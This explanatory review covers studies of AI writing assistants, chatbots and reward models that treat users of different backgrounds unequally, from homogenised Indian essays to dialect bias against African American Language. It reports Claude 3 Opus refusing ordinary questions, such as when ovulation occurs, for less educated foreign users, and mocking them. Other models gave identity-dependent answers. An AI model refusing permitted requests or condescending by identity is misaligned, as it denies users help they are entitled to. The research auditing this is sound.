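The conclusion rests on another measure, writing speed divided by the number of accepted suggestions. Indian writers scored lower on it, with a Cliff's delta of 0.27. (Cliff's delta is the chance that a random essay from one group scores higher than one from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower.) But this measure uses a writer's overall speed rather than how much suggestions increased it. Suppose two people each write 24 words a minute with or without suggestions. If one accepts two suggestions and the other accepts four, they score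 12 and 6. Indian writers accepted more suggestions and were slower even without them, so they could score lower even if each suggestion helped them just as much.

The researchers also report that Indian writers had to change suggestions more often than American writers, in 63.5% of essays compared with 59.4%. They got a highly significant result by treating 100 random resamples of the same essays as 100 separate measurements. With only 144 Indian and 116 American essays, a gap of four percentage points could easily be chance. There is better evidence that Indian writers used more of the model's text and saved about as much time as American writers.

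### Movement toward American style

Agarwal and colleagues compared styles by turning each essay into an embedding and calculating the cosine similarity between essays on the same topic. The table gives the increase in similarity as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Essays compared | Increase in similarity (d) |
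|---|---|
| Indian essays with one another | 0.26 |
| American essays with one another | 0.33 |
| Indian with American, when both groups had suggestions | 0.44 |
| Indian with American, when only the Indians had suggestions | 0.22 |
| Indian with American, when only the Americans had suggestions | 0.12 |

Suggestions made everyone's essays more alike, apparently because both groups moved toward GPT-4o's style. Based on the last two rows, this style appears closer to American writing, though the researchers report no test of the difference between 0.22 and 0.12. They also count every pair of essays as a separate observation, even though each essay appears in dozens of pairs, so their significance tests overstate the certainty of the results.

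Vocabulary gives clearer evidence of which group's writing moved toward the other's. Without suggestions, Indian writers used fewer different words relative to essay length than Americans did (d = 0.41). With suggestions, their vocabulary became as varied as the Americans', which did not change.

Suggestions also made the two groups' emails harder to tell apart, even though the emails contain no festivals or foods. A program trained to distinguish Indian from American writers correctly classified 82.9% of the emails written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them. Always answering "Indian" would have been correct 55% of the time. Better grammar does not seem to explain this, since suggestions reduced grammatical errors by a similar amount in both groups.

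Embedding comparisons can mislead when texts differ in length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that an apparent shift in political discussions on Reddit came mostly from changes in comment length. This is mainly a risk for studies that follow texts over time. Among the studies they reviewed, 14 compared groups at a single time using embeddings from commercial services or models built to compare sentences, and they rated none of these as at risk. The comparison of Indian and American essays is of this kind, and all four groups wrote essays of similar length.

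### Two essays about Diwali

One Indian participant who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with their family during Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honoring cows. Another, who had suggestions from GPT-4o, wrote about lights, sweets and new clothes, and accepted a phrase calling Diwali "a time filled with happiness and warmth". That essay still mentions fireworks, oil lamps and cleaning the house to welcome prosperity, but much of the suggested text could describe almost any holiday.

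Because two different people wrote these essays, nobody knows what the second writer would have written alone. Some essays written with suggestions are also rich in detail. One about Ugadi, a South Indian new year festival, describes offering a special dish to the family's deities before eating it.

The autocomplete format may explain some of the blandness. The model has no information about how a particular family celebrates Diwali, so it suggests words that would suit almost anyone. The same would be true of an American family's Thanksgiving, which fits the finding that American essays also became more alike.

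There is little evidence that suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three Indian writers with suggestions chose sushi as their favorite food, compared with none without suggestions, but Christmas was about equally popular in both groups. The researchers report that 54% of Indians chose an Indian public figure without suggestions and 44% with them. However, in their list of names, 23 of the 36 people with suggestions (64%) chose an Indian figure. The 44% seems to come from counting each name once, however many people chose it.

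### Other models and countries

Using a model made for Indian users may help only slightly. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) gave some Indian writers suggestions from Sarvam-M, an Indian model, and compared the resulting essays with ones Indians had written alone. The average similarity was 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.559 with GPT-4o. When one participant wrote about India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue.

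When the researchers told Sarvam-M that the user was Indian, its first suggestions of foods, festivals and public figures were all Indian, but the descriptions stayed generic and similarity rose only to 0.578. This shows that the model could name the right things when asked, but it is less clear whether it could describe them as a particular user would. A better ability check would give it samples of that person's writing. The study's GPT-4o and unaided groups are the same size as the Indian groups in the original experiment. If the researchers reused those essays, this is not an independent replication.

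Research with newer models suggests that the effect does not only push people toward Western styles. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to an imagined boss in their own language. They wrote one alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the drafts. The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and other signs of indirectness per 100 words. Japanese participants used more of these when writing alone.

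| Writers and draft | Change in indirectness from writing alone | Share of final email taken from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, indirect draft | +0.23 | 90% |
| Japanese, direct draft | −3.70 | 87% |
| American, direct draft | −0.53 | 95% |
| American, indirect draft | +4.90 | 94% |

Drafts that clashed with a group's usual style changed the emails about 9 to 16 times as much as drafts that matched it. Participants kept about nine-tenths of every draft, so their emails took on its style, and a draft in an unfamiliar style moved the emails further from how they usually wrote. The larger change does not mean that people find unfamiliar styles more persuasive.

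The experiment probably exaggerates what happens at work, because the researchers picked the most sharply contrasting drafts. The models also wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese, so a Japanese employee might rarely see a draft as direct as the one in the experiment. The analysis excluded anyone who did not request both drafts, which was 36% of the Americans but only 3% of the Japanese. Some of the Americans who declined said they wanted to sound genuine or did not trust AI with delicate matters.

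Other studies suggest that AI changes how people express ideas more than the ideas themselves, provided the ideas are their own. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to invent metaphors. The metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas. When people invented their own and AI only helped explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without AI, but the metaphors and explanations together became more alike. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found that programs submitted to coding contests from 2019 to 2026 became more alike in their wording, but found no sign that contestants' approaches were converging. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the writing more uniform but left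 the core content unchanged.

### What accepting a suggestion reveals

A company that judged autocomplete by acceptance would conclude that it served Indian writers better than Americans, because the Indian writers accepted more suggestions and kept more of the suggested text. In the email experiment, the share of text that people kept barely depended on whether the draft suited their usual style. Americans took 95% of their email from a draft that did and 94% from one that did not.

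Similarity to a group's usual style doesn't measure fidelity either, because an Indian writer may want to sound American in a job application or may welcome a more varied vocabulary. No participant in either experiment was asked beforehand how they wanted to sound.

Someone who accepts the suggestion "happiness and warmth" may have meant exactly that, come to prefer the phrase after seeing it, or taken it to save typing. Each explanation has some support.

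An accepted suggestion may match the writer's intent, because people can easily ignore suggestions they dislike. Participants in the original experiment accepted 12% of the suggestions they saw, and many ignored suggestions of pizza and Christmas to write about what they had in mind. But they did not necessarily dislike every suggestion they ignored. They dismissed 69% of the rejected suggestions within half a second, perhaps without reading them.

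Suggestions can also change what people intend to write. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people writing with AI move from asking what they think to asking whether they agree with the suggestion. If a writer had no particular phrase in mind, the suggestion may not override any earlier intent. Rating data has a similar problem if people form a preference only when asked for one.

Participants in the original experiment may plausibly have accepted suggestions to save effort, since they received $2 however long they took and each accepted suggestion brought them closer to the 50-word minimum. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted that experiment for 149 Indian and American writers, again using GPT-4o. Indians still relied on suggestions more, for 44% of their text compared with 18% for Americans, but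 the two groups modified suggestions at similar rates.

Some participants first saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to survey questions about values, such as the importance of family and religion. Suggestions made up 24% of the text for people who saw the chart at the start, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart. Two other versions, in which people answered the same questions themselves before seeing the chart, had no clear effect. The drop in the first group suggests that people had not accepted suggestions only because they wanted those exact words. But most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so it may have made people warier of AI in general, and some may have turned down phrases that suited them.

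A better experiment would ask people before they write how they want to sound and which details matter to them. It would then offer two suggestions at once, a common phrase and one based on samples of their own writing, with a single keystroke for either. Some weeks later, the researchers would show them two complete versions of the text, without saying which was which, and ask which they would rather send. The explanations predict different results:

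| Why people accept the common phrase | Wishes stated beforehand | Choice when both take one keystroke | Choice weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is what they wanted | Fit the common phrase | Common phrase | Common phrase |
| Seeing it changed what they wanted | Do not fit it | Common phrase | Common phrase, if the change lasts |
| It saves effort | Do not fit it | Phrase in their own style | Version in their own style |

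Some participants should write without any suggestions and make the same choice weeks later, since tastes can change for other reasons. The personalized phrases would also have to be as fluent as the common ones, or people might reject them for being badly written.

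## Chatbots that answer differently depending on who asks

Anyone who asks a chatbot a science question wants the correct answer, so researchers can keep the question the same and change only what the chatbot is told about the user. If one user gets the correct answer and another does not, the model could have answered both correctly. In tests of photo editors, a good result for one user was weak evidence that the model could do as well for another, because their faces differed. With chatbots the task is identical, so identity tests are the most direct application of the Codex test.

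These differences could still have innocent explanations. A description of the user makes the prompt longer and can distract a model, and the same question can get different answers by chance.

### Exam questions from users with different backgrounds

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short description of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. A thousand were science exam questions from SciQ, and the rest came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The users described differed in education, English proficiency and country. One was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and another was a Russian villager who liked fishing and old cars and wrote imperfect English.

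One experiment used matched descriptions of Americans and Iranians with the same hobbies and similar wording but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | No description | American, more educated | Iranian, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
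| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 answered about equally well for all four users here, though it lost two to three points with another set of descriptions of less educated users. Llama did worse with every description, including the educated American's, so its losses may come partly from being distracted by the descriptions. Claude did almost as well for educated users as with no description, but much worse for the less educated Iranian. For at least 26 of every 100 questions, it could give the correct answer but did not give it to this user.

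Some of these failures were refusals. Across both sets of questions, Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.6% when given no description of the user. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of the time for every group. Claude told a user from a Russian village that it could not discuss which bombs release the most heat and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead, but it answered "nuclear" when given no description of the user. It also declined to tell a villager when ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question was unrelated to his hobbies.

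When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users and in less than 1% of its responses to highly educated ones. Some of this language may have been role-play. When asked about investing, Claude replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters," apparently speaking as the villager. The prompt was only a description followed by a question, so a model could take it as a request to play a character. A sentence saying that the description was of the user might have removed this ambiguity. But the ambiguity can't explain the refusals in which Claude clearly addressed the user.

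Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that human feedback contributed. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistakes, and training may discourage a model from answering when the answer might mislead someone. If so, Claude's answers reflected a guess about what people like this user would accept, or its developer's wish for caution, when the user had only asked a question. The study tested neither idea. The researchers also warn that their descriptions of users, most of them written by a language model, were caricatures that may have exaggerated the results. All three models are now obsolete.

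### The same chats under different names

OpenAI published a much larger study that October. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new responses as if the users had different names. "First-person" fairness means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than people it assesses, such as job applicants. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, either because its memory feature had saved it or the user had entered it in a profile called Custom Instructions.

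The researchers used 1.1 million English messages across 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter. They compared names typical of women and men, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White Americans. To protect privacy, they included only chats whose settings permitted this kind of analysis and removed personal information. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, compared the responses so that people would not have to read private chats. Human raters checked its judgments on conversations from two public collections, and the researchers checked that nothing they published was specific enough to identify anyone.

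GPT-4o's ratings of GPT-4o mini's responses on nine qualities, including accuracy and clarity, showed no statistically significant differences by gender or race. GPT-4o also checked for pairs of responses that together reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. The rate of gender stereotyping was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats for all the models tested. It was highest for requests to write a story, at over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1% for the newer models.

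The gender results are the most reliable because GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated strongly with people's ratings (0.86), compared with only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users. An average over random chats also includes many requests for which the user's name could hardly matter, such as "What is 44:4".

In one example from the paper, the user's name affected how ChatGPT interpreted an ambiguous request. The user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT gave education projects more often to users with female names and engineering projects more often to users with male names. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference disappeared.

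### Separating a gap from random variation

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a single pair of responses is weak evidence that a model answers two users differently. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time for everyone. If two users each ask once, the chance that exactly one of them gets the correct answer is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. An auditor who saw only one correct and one incorrect answer might wrongly conclude that the model's accuracy depended on who was asking.

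The solution is to ask many times as each user and compare the rates. If both users' true rate is p and the auditor asks n times as each, the observed difference will usually fall within

±1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

of zero. This range covers chance differences 95% of the time. With p at 70%, it is about 40 percentage points either way for ten attempts per user and 4 points for a thousand.

Eloundou and colleagues handled chance by subtracting reversed stereotypes. Suppose that a share *a* of responses to women and a share *b* of responses to men suggest nursing, and the rest suggest medicine. A randomly chosen pair then fits the stereotype with probability a(1 − b) and reverses it with probability b(1 − a). The net rate is

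a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b

If both shares are 50%, a quarter of pairs fit the stereotype by chance, but another quarter reverse it, so the net rate is zero. If the shares are 60% and 50%, the net rate is 10%. In the study, reversed pairs were about a tenth as common as stereotyped ones across tasks, so chance explains little of what GPT-4o flagged.

As the ECE example shows, an auditor also needs several questions, phrasings and names. Researchers can remove randomness by always taking the model's most probable next word, but that measures only one response per prompt, while real users would receive a range.

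### Why the two studies left different impressions

The two 2024 studies report fairly similar results for OpenAI's models, although they seem to contradict each other. Poole-Dayan and colleagues got their worst results from Claude, which OpenAI did not test, and found small or no losses for GPT-4. The studies also examined different traits, as OpenAI varied gender and race, whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues found the largest drops for people with little education, especially those from abroad.

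The studies also gave the models different information about the user. A first name reveals much less than a paragraph in broken English about village life. Each Custom Instructions profile also came with an instruction telling ChatGPT that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and should be ignored unless it was directly related. In the first study, the description was part of the user's own message. The way a product presents a name to the model also matters. For GPT-4o mini, stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from memory as when it came from Custom Instructions.

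Finally, unlike exam questions, most everyday requests have no known answers, so GPT-4o may have missed factual errors that an answer key would reveal. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing names cannot capture differences in how people write or what they ask about, and cite the earlier study's findings on limited English.

A name alone did seem to matter for Claude. The first study included descriptions of men and women that differed only in the name, and Claude scored 1 to 3 points lower on TruthfulQA for the highly educated women than for the matching men. The study used so few names that the gap could reflect the particular names as much as gender.

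Two newer studies found few refusals, but neither repeated the factual questions that Claude refused in 2024. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports that two models never refused career advice to any of eight identity groups, although the amount of hedging varied. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found a refusal rate of 0.04% in a November 2026 test of questions from an eating disorder forum.

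### Memories that change test scores

A chatbot with a memory may know much more about a user than their name. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu et al., 2025) tested the emotional understanding of 15 models with and without a stored profile of the user. The questions were about other people, so the user's background should make no difference to the answers. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the correct answer is that he feels joy, rather than pride, relief, hope or guilt.

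The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 profiles. The advantaged version of a historian held a prestigious chair at an Ivy League university and had inherited wealth. The disadvantaged version taught at three community colleges and rented a moldy basement. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
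| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

For several strong models, adding any profile lowered scores more than changing an advantaged profile to a disadvantaged one. Llama 3.2's score fell 20 points when the profile described a wealthy user, and fewer than 3 points further when it described a poor one. Much of the drop may come from distraction, because irrelevant text can also lower scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 69% to 44% when unrelated conversations came before the question. The gap between the two profiles is better evidence of unequal service than the total drop, since both profiles add similar material. Differences in the profiles' length, readability or sentiment did not explain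 the results.

The direction of the gap varied by model and trait. In a related test of emotional advice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower for women than for men, while Qwen3 4B in its reasoning mode scored higher for non-binary users than for men. Brief statements about income, disability or dropping out of high school made no significant difference in the three models Fang and colleagues checked, including Llama 4 Maverick, which had a 5-point gap with the full profiles. That check used only ten profiles, so it could have missed small effects.

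Fang and colleagues also trained two small models on about 500 pairs of answers to questions in which the user's background was irrelevant. With Gemma-2-2B, advantaged users went from a 5.5-point lead to a 2.3-point deficit, and accuracy rose by 10 points. The model became slightly worse at following instructions, perhaps because it had learned to ignore part of the prompt.

### One group, several cues

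To test how a chatbot treats a group, researchers must choose a *cue*, the piece of information that tells the model who is asking. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six cues on seven models, including GPT-4o mini. Four cues gave a name or an explicit statement such as "I am female" in either the user's message or the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before the conversation. The other two were earlier conversations, written by people or by an AI model. The researchers used five versions of each cue and asked each question three times, collecting more than 10 million responses.

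They looked for gaps by age, gender and race on eight tasks, making 24 cases for each cue. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) measured how often models could guess a user's race from such cues. Their results for GPT-5.2 help to show what the cues convey:

| Cue | Cases with a significant gap (Weeber and colleagues) | Black users GPT-5.2 identified as Black (Tonneau and colleagues) |
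|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 of 24 (in the system prompt) | 9–36% |
| Earlier chats written by people | 9 of 24 | Under 2% |
| Explicit statement | 20 of 24 (in the user's message) | 99% |

An audit using names in the system prompt would have found almost no problem, while one using explicit statements would have found gaps nearly everywhere. Which group was worse off also depended on the cue. When models judged who was at fault in a personal dispute, chat histories often lowered accuracy for White users and raised it for Black users, while explicit statements did the opposite. Human chat histories produced a gap in nine cases, and in only two of those did any other cue produce the same gap.

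Tonneau and colleagues found similar reversals in 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. For both race and gender, at least two cues pointed in opposite directions in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. A single cue differed from the direction most cues agreed on in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. The majority could be wrong, so these figures measure disagreement more than error.

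An audit that signals users' identity with a single cue, such as their names, supports conclusions only about that cue. It might show that a chatbot treats users with typically Black names the same as others, but not that it treats Black users the same. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that real users give off and reporting each result separately, since an average could hide opposite effects. Auditors should also report the size of each gap, because even a trivial gap can be statistically significant with millions of responses.

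The chat histories changed the advice even though models could rarely identify the user's race from them. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) traced much of the effect to the topics people had discussed. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B by adding questions about salary and other advice to thousands of real conversations. Where average salary advice differed significantly between demographic groups, the largest gap averaged only $342 and never exceeded $883, but advice differed by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

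These models always chose the most probable next word, so random variation cannot explain the differences. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary suggestions, and conversations about budgets or job hunting led to lower ones. Younger people talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower suggestions. A model can therefore disadvantage a group without identifying its members. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions.

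### When a different answer is the right one

A chatbot that gave everyone identical answers would serve many people badly. Someone with little science education may want simpler words, and a person with a nut allergy needs a different recipe. A chatbot should adapt its answer to information about a user only when the user would want it to. Simpler words can help if the facts stay correct, but no user benefits from getting the wrong date for ovulation because the chatbot knows they like fishing.

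Differences in advice are harder to judge. Weeber and colleagues found that models told older users to see a doctor over 10 percentage points more often when those users stated their age. Doctors had checked that the correct answers to these questions did not depend on traits like age, but the researchers concede that the same symptoms can mean different things in different people. Tiredness and nausea, for instance, can be signs of a heart attack in women. The salary questions in these studies, by contrast, already gave the job, location and experience, so a user has no obvious reason to want an earlier chat about a holiday to change the answer.

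Auditors can reduce such disputes by deciding in advance which answers may vary. Fang and colleagues asked people whether two users from different backgrounds might reasonably answer each emotional question differently, and removed nine of the 42 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users was 4.8 points on what appears to be the full test, but 1.3 on the remaining 33 questions. DeepSeek-R1's gap did not shrink, so adaptation to the user is a less plausible justification for it.

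The results of the eating disorder study by Wang and colleagues show both good adaptation and apparent bias. They gave 97 questions from the forum to GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, with short biographies that varied the user's race, gender and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. A Claude model scored the responses for safety on seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered eating. Personalization can make responses less safe, but disclosing an eating disorder raised the scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100. Most people would want a chatbot to be more careful after such a disclosure.

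The models were also more careful with thin users. Gemma and GLM scored about 15 points higher for users with a low BMI than for those with a high one, and Qwen scored 25 points higher. Some extra caution makes sense, since losing weight is especially dangerous for someone who is underweight. But people of any size can have an eating disorder, and 70% of the biographies signaled one. Women also received safer responses than men, and White users safer ones than Black or Asian users, generally by less than five points. Nothing in the questions justified the racial gap. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain, because the Claude judge also saw the biographies, and a clinician checked its scores only on responses written without biographies.

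A heavier user who asks how to lose weight quickly may get a higher-fidelity answer than a thin user who asks the same thing, and be worse off for it.

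## Whose preferences the training data records

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus answered some users worse than others, and suspected that the people who rated its training data were partly responsible. Testing this requires knowing who the raters were and how they worked. OpenAI published some of this information for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions and a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% (about four people) gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% (about four) as Bangladeshi and 17% (about three) as American. Nearly 90% had a university degree.

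The contractors mostly rated answers to prompts that OpenAI's customers had written, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong. The researchers also influenced the ratings by selecting contractors who tended to agree with them, writing the instructions and answering questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. The resulting data recorded contractors' guesses about what customers wanted, made under OpenAI's guidance.

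When two contractors compared the same answers, they agreed 72.6% of the time, while choosing at random would have produced 50% agreement. If a share p of contractors prefers the more popular answer in every comparison, two random contractors agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 72.6% when p is about 84%, so roughly one contractor in six would be in the minority on a typical comparison. The agreement rate does not show whether the same contractors are usually in the minority, and this is hard to find out because OpenAI, to save money, had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

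### How pooling erases a minority

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. If each rater always chooses the same way, a reward model trained on the pooled data will score direct answers about 0.41 higher (ln(0.6/0.4)).

This small lead can have a large effect when the developer trains the generator to produce high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues limited how far training could change the generator by subtracting a penalty from the score, with a strength called β. Under such a penalty, the generator with the highest possible total follows this rule:

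odds of a direct answer after training = odds before training × e^(difference in scores / β)

If the generator was direct half the time before training (odds of 1), it would end up direct 60% of the time with β at 1, matching the raters, and 98% of the time with β at 0.1. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, which gives odds of more than 600 million to one in favor of a direct response. Real training stops well short of this limit but moves the generator in the same direction.

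The table shows how often users would get the kind of answer they prefer, assuming that they are split in the same way as the raters:

| Generator | Users who prefer direct answers | Users who prefer caveats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Direct 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Always direct | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Matches each user | 100% | 100% | 100% |

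Always being direct raises the average from 50% to 60% but never gives the minority what they prefer. More representative raters would not help, because the raters in this example already match the users exactly, but a personalized reward model might.

Gârbacea adds that the harm compounds when people differ in several ways. If users also split 60/40 on formality and on detail, and the three preferences are unrelated, only 0.6³, or 22%, would be in the majority on all three. A model that always followed the majority would give the other 78% at least one thing they did not want.

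The example applies only when the prompt leaves the choice open, because a reward model also takes the prompt as input and can learn to favor caveats when a user asks for them. It also assumes that people disagree with each other. If everyone preferred direct answers on the same 60% of questions and caveats on the rest, one reward model could learn which style suits each question and serve everybody. To tell these two cases apart, researchers need to know who gave each rating.

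### Linking each rating to a person

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records how 1,500 people born in 75 countries rated 21 language models in November and December 2023. They first answered a survey about their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI. Then they held 8,011 conversations, writing their own opening prompts and scoring up to four answers to each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". An anonymous ID links every score to the survey answers of the person who gave it. Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, they usually judged answers to their own questions.

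Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their values, which they rated at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. The preferences they stated in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. A user's specification can include both stated preferences and reasons for choices, so a developer may have to decide which to follow when they conflict.

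PRISM's participants all spoke English, and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated. PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset, covers only about 100 people but includes their ideology and psychological traits as well as their demographics. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analyzed both datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* to find out how stable people's ratings are.

### The same answers in two dialects

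Preference data can also fail users because it contains little text written the way they write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, and White Mainstream English (WME), their term for what others call Standard American English. They checked whether the models scored the better of two answers higher in both varieties, whereas DialectGen had tested whether image models interpreted regional words correctly.

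Mire and colleagues took 1,843 items without computer code from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The researchers used software to translate all three into African American Language (AAL), with ten grammar rules and ten rules that change spelling to reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" In earlier tests, three AAL speakers had judged each grammar rule to be at least 91.4% accurate. AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated the spelling tool's output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

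All 17 reward models were less accurate in AAL than in WME, by 1 to 7 percentage points. The drop averaged 4 points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. The most accurate model fell from 89% to 85%. When the question about the PIN was in WME, one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that revealed the number. In AAL, it scored the answer "1234" higher. Since it had judged the pair correctly in WME, its error was not simply due to an inability to recognize a privacy violation.

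The researchers also compared the scores that each model gave to the same text in both varieties:

| Texts compared | Models scoring WME higher | Models scoring AAL higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers translated by software | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Texts written and translated by people | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Possible answers to an AAL prompt | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible answers to a WME prompt | 17 | 0 | 0 |

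In the software-translated answers, the preference for WME was moderate to large (Cohen's d of 0.44 to 1.03). But with 2,365 texts written and translated by people, more models favored AAL than favored WME. Mire and colleagues note that most of these texts were tweets, which differ from a chatbot's answers and had no prompt. The reward models may also have scored clumsy text lower whatever its dialect, which could explain some of the lost accuracy too. In their study of safety filters, Kim and colleagues addressed a similar problem by adding random typos to standard English, and the same control would help here.

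Every model also scored WME answers above AAL ones when the prompt was in AAL (d = 0.34 to 0.85), almost as strongly as when the prompt was in WME (0.39 to 0.96). A chatbot trained on these scores would tend to reply in WME whichever variety the user wrote in, though the researchers did not train one to check. The test also used the software translations, so clumsy wording may have exaggerated the preference.

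Some speakers of African American Language (AAL) may welcome replies in White Mainstream English (WME). Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Replying in WME is therefore unfaithful only to users who want something else. A reward model's lower accuracy on AAL is harder to defend, because no user benefits when the model scores the worse answer above the better one.

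An automatic dialect detector detected little AAL in the datasets used to train reward models, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy. If so, hiring more Black raters would not be enough, since they might still be judging text written almost entirely in WME.

### Whose opinions reward models match

A reward model may also favor some people's opinions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the answers of 60 groups of Americans to 493 survey questions. The reward models scored each possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if each model were a population whose members disagreed. For each question, the match between a model and a group was

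match = 1 − distance between their answers / largest possible distance

The match is 1 if the percentages are identical and 0 if, for example, everyone in the group chooses "strongly agree" and the model puts all its weight on "strongly disagree".

The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of group. On questions from PRISM, the best model's match with all participants together was 0.93 and the worst model's was 0.73. But on the American survey, different models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. The models were closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

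This is surprising if reward models simply inherit their raters' opinions, since InstructGPT's contractors, at least, were highly educated. It also differs from earlier research, cited by Gârbacea, in which language models' opinions were closer to those of liberal, educated people. The method may explain the result. If a reward model gives four answers nearly equal scores, the method treats it like a population split evenly among them. Such a model will match a group whose members disagree better than one whose members mostly agree, even if its scores don't reflect any opinion. This would fit the low match for people with extreme views. Comparing the results with those of a hypothetical model that gives every answer the same score would show how much of the ranking this effect accounts for.

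Elle also used three kinds of prompts to tell the reward models which group to answer for. The effects were tiny (0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the target group better without the prompt. Telling these models about the user was not enough to personalize them. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond better.

### From the raters to the users

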